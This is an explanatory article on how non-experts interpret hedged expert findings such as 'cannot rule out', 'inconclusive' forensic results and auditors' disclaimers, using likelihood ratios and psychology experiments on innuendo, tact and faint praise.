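# How non-experts read "cannot rule out" and other hedged findings

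## What a hedged finding says and what it leaves open

A hedged finding is an expert conclusion that stops short of yes or no. For example, a firearms examiner reports that a comparison was inconclusive, a radiologist cannot exclude a tumour, an auditor gives no opinion on a set of accounts, or an AI developer writes that it cannot rule out some dangerous ability in its model. In experiments with patients, mock jurors (research participants who read or watch a case and give a verdict) and other readers, some people took hedged findings as an all-clear, some took them as a warning, and some took nothing from them. These experiments only partly support the common claim that non-experts read a hedged finding as a clean result.

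After the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, mortgage lenders wanted to know whether the outside walls of tall blocks of flats in England would burn, and for many blocks nobody could tell them. Valuers who inspected these flats reported a value of £0. A spokesperson for the lender Nationwide told Mortgage Solutions (2019) that the valuers could not provide a valuation and so returned a zero in the interim. Many people took the zero literally. Baguley (2018), a director at the surveyors' professional body RICS, noted in a set of slides that "flats are worthless" had become a common narrative since the fire. Flat Living, a property-management outlet, quoted a speaker who tried to correct this view by saying that the £0 was a technique for putting the valuation on hold until more information came in.

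Another speaker in the Mortgage Solutions article argued that zero was the right price and not only a placeholder, because no prudent buyer would take on a liability of unknown size. On either account, the valuer had not found the wall to be dangerous and did not know whether it was.

### Types of hedged statement

Other professions have stock phrases for the same predicament, and the phrases differ in how much the expert has asserted.

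An expert who writes "cannot rule out" or "cannot exclude" asserts very little. Philosophers call this a claim of epistemic possibility, meaning possibility relative to what somebody knows. PhilPapers' *Epistemic Possibility* roughly defines a thing as possible in this sense if the person does not know it to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* says that someone who calls a theory possible claims only that its truth and its falsehood are each consistent with the available information. So an examiner who says she cannot exclude a gun is telling the court about the limits of her knowledge. She has given no probability, and her statement would be true whether the probability was 2 per cent or 98. She has also left open whether another laboratory could have excluded the gun.

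"Inconclusive" is often a category on a fixed scale, with its own criteria. Under the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023), the department's examiners may report that they identified the source of a mark, excluded a source, or found the comparison inconclusive. They can report "inconclusive" only if all the class characteristics agree (features that many guns share, such as calibre) but the individual characteristics (the microscopic marks of one particular gun) are not enough to identify or exclude the gun. An examiner who reports it has therefore found that the gun is of the right kind. Readers can't tell from the word alone whether the microscopic marks looked similar, because the department accepts three grounds for it: some similarity, no similarity, or some dissimilarity, none of them enough for a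 firm conclusion. AFTE, the firearm examiners' professional association, has listed three corresponding grades of "inconclusive" since 1992. *Inconclusive Results*, a National Institute of Justice training page for new examiners, lists damage, wear and marks made by two different tools among the possible causes.

AFTE keeps "unsuitable for examination" as a separate category, and medicine makes a similar distinction. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, separate tests that failed from tests that worked but gave an unclear answer. If skin bacteria contaminate a urine sample, the laboratory can usually repeat the test. A valid reading in the range where healthy and sick people overlap would still be unclear if the test were repeated. An expert who calls a sample unsuitable is, on the face of it, making a claim only about the sample, not about the disease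 or the crime. But a failed test can still provide evidence about the disease. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which the weight of the valve, a product of calcification, was related to whether doctors could interpret the image.

"No evidence found" is ambiguous in a different way. Thompson, Scurich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, distinguish negative evidence from missing evidence using the example of gunshot residue, the particles that a firing gun can leave on the shooter. The evidence is negative if the police test a suspect's hands and find no residue, and missing if they never test. A witness could truthfully say "there is no evidence of residue" in both cases, but only the test result provides information about the suspect. Even when the police did test, the witness's statement doesn't include how good the test was at finding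 residue.

The most formal hedge is the auditor's disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor cannot give an opinion on the accounts. In an adverse opinion, by contrast, the auditor states that the accounts do not present the finances fairly (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, again disclaimed an opinion on the federal accounts in March 2026. GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) attributes this to faults the auditors found, including serious financial management problems at the Department of Defense. Even so, it explains that an auditor issues a disclaimer after failing to get enough evidence for an opinion and concluding that the effects of "undetected misstatements, if any" could be both large and widespread. The words "if any" mean that the auditor is not asserting that any figure is wrong.

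In England, auditors came to use the same wording when they ran out of time. Only one per cent of councils and other local bodies had published audited accounts on time for 2022/23, so the government set a legal deadline of 13 December 2024 for clearing the backlog. It expected the deadline to lead to hundreds of disclaimers. The UK government's *Addressing the local audit backlog* (2024) asks readers not to judge these bodies unfairly and says that auditing standards require auditors to explain the cause of each disclaimer. The Financial Reporting Council, the audit regulator, adds that a disclaimer does not mean the auditor did no work. A reader who sees only the words "no opinion" cannot tell whether the auditor of a council ran out of time or a department has lost track of its assets.

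A refusal to certify is even vaguer, because an auditor may decline to sign either after finding the accounts false or after being unable to tell whether they are. When the National Audit Office disclaimed the UK's Whole of Government Accounts in June 2026, the headline of Dunton (2026), *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts*, described the disclaimer as a refusal. The article gives the full reason: 107 English local authorities had sent no data and another 280 had sent unaudited data. The head of the audit office still called the accounts a "useful tool".

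### The likelihood ratio

Readers need to know how strong the evidence behind any of these phrases is. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, shows that anyone can calculate this ratio by counting, provided that experts have judged enough samples whose true origin the researchers knew.

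Take an examiner who compares a cartridge case with 100 guns that fired it and 100 that did not. The counts below are invented.

| Examiner's result | Guns that fired the cartridge | Guns that did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Inconclusive | 18 | 54 | 1/3 |
| Exclusion | 2 | 45 | 1/22.5 |

For "inconclusive" the likelihood ratio is 18/54, or 1/3. *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) sets out Bayes' theorem in the form of odds, in which the odds after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 undermines it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it where it was. If a juror thought it an even bet that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge, odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 3, and the probability falls from 50 to 25 per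 cent. The hedge favours the suspect because this examiner usually declares a match when there is one, so her failure to do so is a sign that there was none.

The weight of an "inconclusive" result also depends on which guns are included among those that did not fire the cartridge, even if the examiner's skill stays the same. Suppose the 100 such guns in the table were all of the right calibre, and we add 200 of the wrong calibre, which she excludes at a glance. Inconclusive results then make up 54 of 300, or 18 per cent, the same share as among the guns that did fire. The ratio is 1, so the result is neutral. If we add 800 guns of the wrong calibre instead, the share drops to 54 of 900, or 6 per cent. The ratio is then 18/6, and even odds become 3 to 1 that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge. "Inconclusive" is now incriminating because it implies that the calibre fits. For a juror who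 already knew the calibre, the right ratio is still 1/3, because using the higher ratio would count that fact twice.

Ypma's calculations from published tests of examiners vary in much the same way. "Inconclusive" has a ratio of 2 for fingerprints and 1/2 for footwear marks, and the three grades of inconclusive that bullet examiners use range from 1 down to 1/10. Footwear marks that examiners called unsuitable also have a ratio of 1/2, so even a refusal to examine shifted the odds a little. Ypma offers these as rough estimates. Several of the studies used non-matching pairs that were deliberately hard to tell apart, and a different mix of samples would change the ratios. Reporting habits matter too. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, a re-examination of studies of firearms examiners, reports stark differences between regions in how often examiners reach an inconclusive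 verdict.

This complicates some well-meant advice to lawyers in *Making Something Out of Nothing* (Kulick and Perlin, 2022). Kulick, a public defender, and Perlin, of a DNA analysis company, attack what they call the "inconclusive" fallacy, in which a prosecutor argues from an inconclusive DNA comparison that the defendant was not excluded, must therefore be included, and is guilty. They are right that "not excluded" does not amount to "included". But they also treat every inconclusive result as a likelihood ratio of 1, which would make it irrelevant and inadmissible, and their own slides show that this is not true in general. They write that many laboratories report an inclusion only at a ratio of 1,000 and an exclusion only at 1 in 1,000, and call everything between the two inconclusive. Those laboratories would call a ratio of 500 inconclusive, and also a ratio of 1/500. In the invented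 gun case, a judge who kept the inconclusive result from the jury would be withholding evidence that helps the defendant.

### Detection probability and null results

A null result comes from a test or study that did not find the effect it looked for. Its weight depends mainly on the detection probability, the chance that the test would find the thing if it were there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of people who never fired a gun test positive for residue and 95 per cent test negative. If the test detects residue on 90 per cent of people who did fire, it misses 10 per cent, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 10/95, or roughly 1/10, which is strong evidence in the suspect's favour. If the test detects residue on only 10 per cent of shooters, the ratio is 90/95. A negative result then lowers a 50 per cent probability that the suspect fired to just under 49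 per cent, which is of almost no use to the jury. Thompson and colleagues give the general rule, in a passage that Temple Law School reproduces, that failure to find something is evidence of absence "to the extent the probability of detection exceeds the probability of a false positive".

What a hedged finding supports also depends on the question before the court. Taroni and colleagues imagine a Ms Johnson who says that Mr Smith attacked her and that she spat on his T-shirt. Police arrest him 20 minutes later in the same shirt, and the laboratory finds only his DNA on it. If he was the attacker, her DNA either failed to transfer or was not recovered. If he never met her, there was nothing to find. The likelihood ratio is therefore the probability of that failure, which is below 1, so the result supports Smith. In a second version, everyone agrees that the attacker spat on Johnson, but Smith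 says the attacker was another man. The laboratory finds only Johnson's DNA. Failing to find the attacker's DNA is equally probable whether the spit was Smith's or a stranger's, so the ratio is 1 and the result supports neither side.

Research studies also produce null results, usually called non-significant. A result is statistically non-significant when chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more often than an agreed rate, usually 5 per cent. Such a result does not show that the effect is zero, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

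Thompson and colleagues tested whether jurors take detection probability into account. In their second experiment, 420 people from a jury pool judged a defendant whose hands had shown no residue, after learning that the test would detect residue on a shooter 0, 50, 60, 90 or 100 per cent of the time. They convicted more readily at 0 or 50 per cent than at 100, so they took some account of the detection rate. However, their verdicts did not differ between 50, 60 and 90 per cent. If false positives are negligible, the likelihood ratio falls from 1/2 to 1/10 over that range, so a careful juror would have become less ready to convict. The researchers suspect that jurors use a crude three-step scale, giving the negative test no weight at 0 per cent, a great deal at 100, and a moderate amount anywhere between. In their earlier experiment, with undergraduates, verdicts did not differ significantly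 between 0 and 50 per cent. The researchers inferred that jurors gave the negative test little or no weight at 50, but a non-significant result does not establish that there was no difference.

### All-clear, alarm and neutral readings

A lay reader can conclude that a hedged finding means the feared thing is absent (an all-clear reading), means it is probably present (an alarm reading), or carries no information either way (a neutral reading). People who concluded that the £0 flats were worthless made an alarm reading, and the prosecutor in Kulick and Perlin's example wants the jury to make one.

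None of these readings is an error unless it departs from what the likelihood ratio warrants. With the counts in the gun table, a juror who hears "inconclusive" is right to lean towards innocence, and one who treats it as neutral ignores useful evidence. If the comparison includes 800 guns of the wrong calibre, the juror is right to lean towards guilt instead. The size of the shift also matters. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 1/3 leaves a one-in-four chance that the gun fired the cartridge, so a juror who rules the gun out completely has gone too far.

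What a reader should conclude from a hedged finding also depends on what she believed beforehand, and experiments that overlook this can mistake a correct reading for an error. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and an unclear scan has a likelihood ratio of 3. The scan raises the probability of disease from 0.1 to about 0.3 per cent. A patient who goes home confident that she is healthy is almost certainly right, so her confidence alone does not show that she misread the scan. To detect a misreading, a researcher has to compare what people believe with and without the hedge, and know roughly how much the hedge should change their beliefs. For many hedges, including the auditor's disclaimer, nobody has counts like those for fingerprints, so any estimate of their strength has to rely on when and why experts use the phrase.

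### The burden of proof

The effect of a hedged finding depends on who has to prove what. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt, so an inconclusive forensic comparison is not enough on its own to convict. Mortgage lenders applied the opposite rule after the Grenfell fire, refusing a loan until somebody showed that the building's wall was safe. Some AI developers follow the lenders' rule when they apply stronger safeguards to a model because their tests could not show that it falls below a danger threshold.

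Doctors can be right to investigate further even when a test result has made disease less likely, as in a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. About 15 per cent of the scans (111) were valid but unclear. Shinkins and colleagues argue for counting these as positive if the scan is to replace the usual first examination, because missing a cancer is so harmful and these patients would go on to have the bladder examined with a rigid scope anyway. Counting them as positive lowered the share of patients with a positive scan who had cancer from 99 per cent to 58 per cent. The article's rounded percentages imply that about one in five of all the patients had bladder cancer, but only about one in ten of those with an unclear scan, so an unclear result made cancer less likely.

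A patient in that group sees only that the hospital has called her back. If she infers that the scan showed something bad, she has mistaken a rule about the burden of proof for a finding about her bladder. The owner of the flat valued at £0 made a similar mistake in treating a lender's precaution as the flat's price.

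## How naming a possibility can raise suspicion

The recalled patient and the flat owner were each alarmed by what they inferred from an institution's actions. Hedged findings can also alarm readers when nobody acts on them, because a doctor who cannot rule out a tumour has to mention it. Psychologists have studied three ways this mention might leave a reader more convinced that the tumour is there. Readers may assume that the doctor had a reason to bring it up, her choice of words may draw their attention to it, or they may suspect her of breaking bad news gently.

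### Why readers assume that the expert has grounds

A doctor who has X-rayed a patient's wrist cannot rule out a brain tumour, because a wrist X-ray contains no information about the brain. But a doctor would not normally say so, and a patient who heard it would reasonably wonder what the doctor had noticed. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by treating conversation as cooperative. Listeners assume that speakers follow rules, which he called maxims, such as keeping to what is relevant, saying only what they have evidence for, and giving as much information as the listener needs.

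A reader can get from "we cannot rule out a tumour" to "there may well be a tumour" in a few steps. Taken literally, the sentence describes the limits of the doctor's knowledge. But those limits leave many other conditions open too, and she mentioned only this one, so the reader assumes it matters more than the others. The reader also assumes she would not raise it without evidence, and concludes that something on the scan suggested it, though she has said none of this.

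The maxim about giving enough information can support opposite inferences. A doctor who thought a tumour improbable could have said so, and a reader may conclude that she is worried because she did not. She could also have said that a tumour was probable, and a reader may be reassured that she did not. This second inference might help to explain the weak evidence effect, in which weak evidence for a claim lowers a reader's belief in it. Grice's maxims alone therefore do not predict that a reader will be alarmed, and much depends on what the reader expected the doctor to say.

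Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, tested whether listeners reason about a speaker's grounds. They played taped interviews to male students at the University of Texas. In some tapes the interviewer asked only questions that suited an outgoing woman, such as what she would do to liven up a party. In others all the questions suited a shy woman, such as when she had felt left out of a group. Some students heard the questions with the answers removed. On a scale where 7 was the most extroverted, they rated the woman 4.98 after the outgoing questions and 3.77 after the shy ones, while students who heard no interview rated her 4.40. Those who heard only the questions could tell they were biased, and the more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their conclusions, as if they took the bias as a sign that the interviewer knew something.

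In a second experiment, the researchers told half of the students that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl. Among those who heard only the questions, the effect vanished. Their ratings were 4.10 after the outgoing questions and 4.12 after the shy ones, compared with 5.05 and 3.74 among students who weren't told about the fishbowl. The students had therefore been responding to the interviewer's apparent reasons for asking, not to the mere mention of parties or loneliness. The experiment was about personality, not expert findings, but it comes close to isolating the inference a patient makes when a doctor mentions a tumour.

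The fishbowl didn't help students who also heard the woman's answers. She had given examples of whatever the interviewer asked about, and the students took them at face value. Similarly, a patient whose doctor has mentioned a disease might look for symptoms and find some.

### Innuendo in headlines

Newspapers can also name a suspicion without asserting it. Wegner and other colleagues had studied this kind of innuendo in 1981. According to Swann and colleagues, people tended to infer that the person named was guilty whether the accusation was phrased as a question ("Did Maxwell strike his teacher?") or a denial ("Maxwell did not strike his teacher"). Kapferer, in a chapter on rumours and denials, adds that innuendo persuaded people less than a direct accusation but still left a negative impression, even when the source had little credibility.

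The finding about credibility does not fit easily with Grice's explanation. Swann and colleagues argue that people accept a conjecture only when they can assume that the speaker is rational and knowledgeable, and note that adults often discount what children say. Readers should therefore discount a headline in a newspaper they distrust, as they would a question from the fishbowl. They may assume that even a bad newspaper had some evidence, or the name and the accusation may simply become linked in memory, without any reasoning about the source. One theory of this second kind is that a denial makes the claim more familiar by repeating it, and therefore more believable, but later experiments on corrections have given that theory little support.

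Later work on headlines supports the innuendo finding only in part. In *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks! Or Was She?*, participants rated the plausibility of 24 statements, eight of them related to conspiracy theories, first with no source and then as statements from named newspapers. The study reports a boomerang effect, in which opinion moved in the opposite direction to the headline. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe two experiments comparing questions with statements, which Calvillo and Harris published in 2023. The experiments used headlines that participants already knew to be true or false. Headlines they had earlier seen as statements became more believable, but those they had seen as questions did not. Calvillo and Harris suggest that a question makes people think about accuracy.

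Neither study repeats the 1981 research. Calvillo and Harris measured how seeing a claim twice affected people who knew the facts, whereas somebody who reads that a stranger may have hit his teacher knows nothing beyond the headline. Readers of a hedged finding usually have no other information either. The innuendo effect therefore probably applies to them, but the later results don't provide a good estimate of its size.

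Experts may find it hard to correct a conclusion that readers have drawn for themselves from a hint. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports research in which vague implications were harder to correct than errors stated outright.

### The direction of a phrase

A doctor who puts the chance of recovery at 30 per cent could call recovery "possible" or "not certain". Both are accurate, but the first phrase draws attention to recovery and the second to the failure to recover. Psychologists call this property directionality. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) examined its effects on decisions, predictions and reasoning about probability. Teigen and Brun (2003) sorted such phrases into positive ones, such as "probable" and "possible", and negative ones, such as "not certain" and "doubtful". Participants rated the positive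 phrases as more optimistic when the outcome was good. By the same logic, "possible" should sound gloomier than "not certain" when the outcome is a tumour. *The rational side of decision "bias" based on verbal probabilities* (Gu, Honda and colleagues) reports that people tend to take more risks when they hear positive phrases.

Researchers can find a phrase's direction by asking people to finish a sentence that contains it. People completing "it is possible that the treatment will work, because..." usually give a reason why it would work, whereas after "it is doubtful" they usually give a reason why it would not. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, used this method and also asked participants how well each phrase described probabilities of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. They could predict a phrase's direction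 from these numerical judgements, so direction and probability are not fully separate. People may therefore react differently to "possible" and "doubtful" partly because they attach different numbers to the two words. The study gave only limited support to another of Teigen and Brun's ideas, that strong modifiers intensify a phrase's direction.

"Cannot rule out" is harder to interpret than these simpler phrases. It is a double negative, in which the expert denies having excluded a tumour but keeps the reader thinking about one. The sentence "we cannot rule out a tumour, because..." could naturally end with a reason to suspect a tumour, such as a shadow on the scan, or with a fault in the test, such as a blurred image. If the expert gives no reason, the reader has to guess, and one who imagines a shadow will be more alarmed than one who imagines a blur.

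Hedges from several experts may also reinforce one another. In an earlier study, Mislavsky and Gaertig concluded that two verbal forecasts below 50 per cent push people's estimates lower still, and two above 50 per cent push them higher. Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, objects that they tested only phrases built on "likely" and "unlikely", which differ in direction (whether they point towards the event happening or not happening) as well as in probability. If direction is what matters, someone who hears two agencies call a danger possible could be more worried than someone who hears only one, even if both agencies think the probability is low.

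### Suspected tact

People also use words of probability to be polite. Somebody who tells a friend that he is possibly singing a little flat is usually quite sure of it. *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2005) found that people attach a higher probability to "possibly" and "probably" when the words soften a criticism or an imposition. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) used this to explain the severity bias, the tendency to read the same probability word as a higher probability when the illness is worse. It argued that worse news gives a doctor more reason to be tactful, so more patients read "possibly" as a kindness rather than as a statement of doubt. The usual explanation had been that a frightening illness draws attention to higher probabilities.

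Researchers asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would possibly suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would possibly suffer from deafness. Both conditions had an incidence of about 4 per cent in France. For each condition, participants rated how well each probability from 10 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, matched the one the doctor had in mind. The peak is the value a participant rated as the best match. Participants then said whether the doctor had called the condition possible because he was unsure or to be tactful.

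| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Average peak among those who thought he was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Average peak among those who thought he was tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Average peak among all participants | 59% | 67% |

The difference in suspected tact is large enough to account for the whole severity bias, which is the gap between 59 and 67 per cent. If only 17 per cent of participants had suspected tact about deafness, and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall figure for deafness would have been about 58 per cent. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions showed no bias, with averages of 57 per cent for insomnia and 56 for deafness.

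The experiment is less informative about cause. Participants rated the probabilities before they answered the question about tact, so some may have called the doctor tactful to make sense of a high rating. The figures also don't show that people understand "possibly" as better than even odds, because a participant who found all ten values equally fitting would have a peak of 55 per cent, the average of 10 to 100. The gaps between people who suspected tact and those who did not, 14 points for insomnia and 19 for deafness, are better evidence that suspected tact and a higher reading go together.

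Patients who suspect that a doctor is hedging out of tact have some basis for it. In three experiments in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, participants picked a phrase from a list to communicate a probability, and those who aimed to be polite conveyed a different level of risk from those who aimed to inform. But a doctor may also hedge to avoid the embarrassment of missing a diagnosis, as *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes. Such a doctor might mention a tumour that she thinks very unlikely, and a patient who mistakes this for tact will raise his estimate of the risk when he should lower it.

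### When the suspicion is reasonable

A reader who becomes more suspicious when an expert names a possibility may be reasoning correctly. Like a test result, the mention has a likelihood ratio, which depends on when the expert chooses to mention that possibility. The following example has 1,000 hypothetical patients, 20 of whom have a tumour, and three radiologists who differ in when they mention one.

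| Radiologist's habit | Mentions among the 20 with a tumour | Mentions among the 980 without | Chance of a tumour after a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a tumour when she sees something odd | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Mentions a tumour to protect herself | 18 | 588 | 3% |
| Includes the sentence in every report | 20 | 980 | 2% |

All three radiologists write that they cannot exclude a tumour. The first radiologist's patients are right to become more suspicious, because the chance of a tumour has risen from 2 to 11 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 6. The third radiologist's patients have learned nothing, because her sentence is a standard form, like a question from the fishbowl. None of the patients would be right to conclude that they probably have a tumour, so an alarm reading of even the first radiologist's report greatly overstates the chance.

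The choice of phrase can be informative in the same way. Juanchich and Villejoubert (2009), in *How Do Speakers Choose Uncertainty Phrases to Express Guilt Probabilities?*, studied speakers in a legal setting and connected their choice of phrase with its direction as well as its numerical meaning. If a radiologist writes "cannot exclude a tumour" when she could have written "no sign of a tumour", a reader has some reason to think that she leaned towards a tumour, unless her department requires the phrase.

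Readers seldom know which habit they are dealing with. The students who heard about the fishbowl stopped drawing conclusions from the questions, so people can adjust when they learn how a subject came up. A patient with a one-line report has no such explanation. Assuming that the radiologist had a reason for raising a possibility is a sensible default, because speakers in ordinary conversation usually have a reason for what they mention.

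### Mobile phones and "possibly carcinogenic"

In May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the radio waves from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". *International and National Expert Group Evaluations*, a review of research on such radiation, describes how 30 scientists from 14 countries reached this conclusion. Studies of people had found no increase in two kinds of brain tumour, glioma and meningioma, among mobile phone users in general, but had found more gliomas among those with the most total hours of use. The scientists judged the evidence from animals "limited" and the evidence for a biological mechanism "weak".

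IARC's label was a fixed category, Group 2B. It ranked below Group 1, for agents with strong evidence that they cause cancer in humans, and Group 2A, for those that probably do. It ranked above Group 3, for agents that IARC could not classify because the evidence was insufficient, and Group 4, for those that probably do not cause cancer. *Mind the uncertainties*, a study of how the Swedish public perceives cancer risks, stresses that the groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk or the exposure at which it rises. An agent that might cause a thousand extra cancers in a million people could therefore be in Group 2B if the evidence is thin, while one that certainly causes a single extra cancer belongs in Group 1.

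A lay reader could therefore misread the label in two ways, by taking "possibly" as an everyday estimate of probability or by taking the category as a measure of danger. *Exposure Knowledge and Perception of Wireless Communication Technologies* remarks that the phrase sounds dramatic although it is only a weak indication, and that IARC had put coffee in a similar category. It also describes Group 2B as the weakest category that still points towards cancer. The boundary with Group 3 matters for readers because a difference in the degree of evidence changes the wording from "not classifiable", which names no danger, to "possibly carcinogenic", which names a frightening one.

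The politeness account predicts that people would take "possibly" to mean a high probability here, because cancer is severe. The account fits this case less well than a medical consultation, since an agency addressing the whole world has less reason for tact than a doctor giving a patient bad news. Readers might still suspect officials of trying to avoid a panic. Precautions can add to the impression of danger. *Exposure Knowledge and Perception* gives the example of rules against putting phone masts near kindergartens, which a parent could easily take as confirmation that masts are harmful.

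It was reasonable to become somewhat more suspicious of phones in 2011. IARC does not choose its subjects at random, and someone who had never connected phones with cancer learned that a panel of scientists had found a signal among the heaviest users. Someone who already knew about that signal learned very little more from the label. Neither reader could learn from the label how likely phones were to cause cancer.

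Scientists still disagree about whether Group 2B is the right category. *International and National Expert Group Evaluations* cites a later analysis of 88 publications on human cells, which found no sign of the kind of genetic damage that would support it. *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*, which argues for stricter rules, cites analyses concluding that newer animal experiments could justify raising the radiation's classification to "probable" or even "known". IARC's advisers recommended a new evaluation as a high priority in 2019 and again in 2024, but the agency had not announced a date when that article appeared.

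## How a weak or missing conclusion can be taken for an all-clear

People alarmed by the "possibly carcinogenic" label were reacting to what the agency had mentioned, but readers can also react to what an expert leaves out. A patient whose doctor says she cannot rule out a tumour may go home relieved, because he thinks she would have told him if she had seen one. Like the alarmed patient, he assumes that doctors have reasons for what they say, but he draws his conclusion from the fact that she did not diagnose a tumour.

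### Faint praise

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference mainly through letters of recommendation. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, imagine a maths teacher who recommends a pupil, James, for a university maths course by writing only that he is punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, but a reader will probably think less of James than before. That seems to break the rules of probability, because if a teacher is more likely to call a good candidate punctual than a bad one, the remark should raise the reader's opinion of James a little, or at worst leave it unchanged.

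Harris and colleagues propose that the reader is reacting to the missing sentence about maths. A missing sentence is informative only if the source would normally have included it. They call this property epistemic closure and illustrate it with a railway timetable. If the timetable for the 12:45 from Cardiff to London doesn't list Oxford, a passenger can be confident that the train won't stop there, because timetables list every stop. The passenger couldn't be as confident if a friend had named a few stations from memory. Closure is a matter of degree, and a teacher's reference falls somewhere between the two.

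To put this into Bayes' theorem, let *h* be the hypothesis that James is good at maths. The teacher can write that he is good at it (*e*), write that he is not (*¬e*), or write nothing about it (*n*). The probability that James is bad at maths, given that the teacher wrote nothing, is

P(¬h | n) = P(¬h) × P(n | ¬h) / P(n)

Here P(¬h) is the reader's probability, before reading the letter, that James is bad at maths, P(n | ¬h) is the chance that the teacher would say nothing about the maths ability of a pupil who is bad at it, and P(n) is the chance that he would say nothing about it for a pupil of unknown ability. The teacher either makes one of the two explicit statements or says nothing, so P(n | ¬h) = 1 − [P(e | ¬h) + P(¬e | ¬h)].

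The reader should think less of James whenever the teacher is less likely to keep quiet about a good mathematician than about a bad one (P(n | h) < P(n | ¬h)). This is true of a teacher who wants to help and does not lie. If the teacher knows nothing about James's maths, the two probabilities are equal and the silence is uninformative. Silence from a teacher who prefers to pass on bad news may even be a good sign. The same three researchers later presented the formula as a general framework for predicting when faint praise will do harm (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*).

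In one experiment, 95 students at Cardiff University read a fictional application to study maths and rated from 0 to 100 whether the applicant, James, should get a place. They then read that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". One group read this remark from the maths teacher who had taught him throughout his A-level course, and another read it from a personal tutor who met him once a term. A third group read a reference in which the maths teacher first described James as sharp and clever, then added the same remark.

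Ratings fell when the maths teacher made only the weak remark, and rose when he made it after strong praise. They did not change reliably when the tutor made it. The rise counts against an older theory that people average the evidence they receive. If they did, a weak remark should do most harm after a strong one, because it would lower the average.

The comparison between teacher and tutor is weaker evidence. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it counts an effect in only one direction. Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee was to praise James's maths, criticise it or leave it out, first if James was good at maths and then if he was not. Only four of the 62 students who had read the weak remark alone gave answers implying that silence about his maths was not a bad sign. So most students in the tutor's group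 must have thought that even the tutor's silence was a bad sign, yet on average their ratings hardly changed. The formula predicted the direction of the change better than its size. Its predictions correlated with the students' ratings at 0.43, so they accounted for a little under a fifth of the variation.

### The formula applied to "cannot rule out danger"

The same formula works for a hedged finding if the hedge takes the place of the teacher's silence. Suppose that a flat owner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the outside wall of her building is dangerous. A surveyor inspects it and can write "dangerous", "safe" or "cannot rule out danger". He writes the third. The probability that the wall is dangerous is now

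P(danger | hedge) = 0.2 × P(hedge | danger) / [0.2 × P(hedge | danger) + 0.8 × P(hedge | safe)]

The answer depends on how often this surveyor hedges about each kind of wall. The table gives invented figures for three surveyors.

| Surveyor | Hedges if the wall is dangerous | Hedges if the wall is safe | Chance of danger after a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often calls dangerous walls dangerous, seldom calls safe walls safe | 15% | 60% | 6% |
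| Often calls safe walls safe, seldom calls dangerous walls dangerous | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Had too little access to judge most walls | 80% | 80% | 20% |

If the first surveyor wrote the report, the owner has good reason to feel relieved, because he would probably have condemned a dangerous wall, but she still can't be certain the wall is safe. If the second surveyor wrote it, she should worry, because he would probably have cleared a safe wall. The third surveyor's report shouldn't change her view of the wall's safety. All three wrote the same sentence, so to interpret it she has to know which firmer statement the surveyor would otherwise have made.

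A hedge also differs from the teacher's silence because it names what the reader fears. The owner must therefore interpret both the mention of danger and the missing verdict, which may suggest opposite conclusions. The percentages in the table cover both, because they record how often each surveyor writes the whole sentence.

### The weak evidence effect

Weak evidence for a claim can also make people believe it less when nobody is writing a reference or arguing a case. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, whose experiments Brown University (2011) announced, named this the weak evidence effect.

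One question in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Participants who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower answers than those who did not, although other people who saw the sentence about the credit by itself rated it as evidence in favour. The researchers ran a similar test with 98 people a month before the American mid-term elections of 2010. Scharfenberg (2011), in *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, reports that some participants read only that House of Representatives elections were coming up, while others also read that one Republican candidate in Colorado had won a newspaper's endorsement. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) illustrated the effect with the same item and the question of whether the Republicans would win the House.

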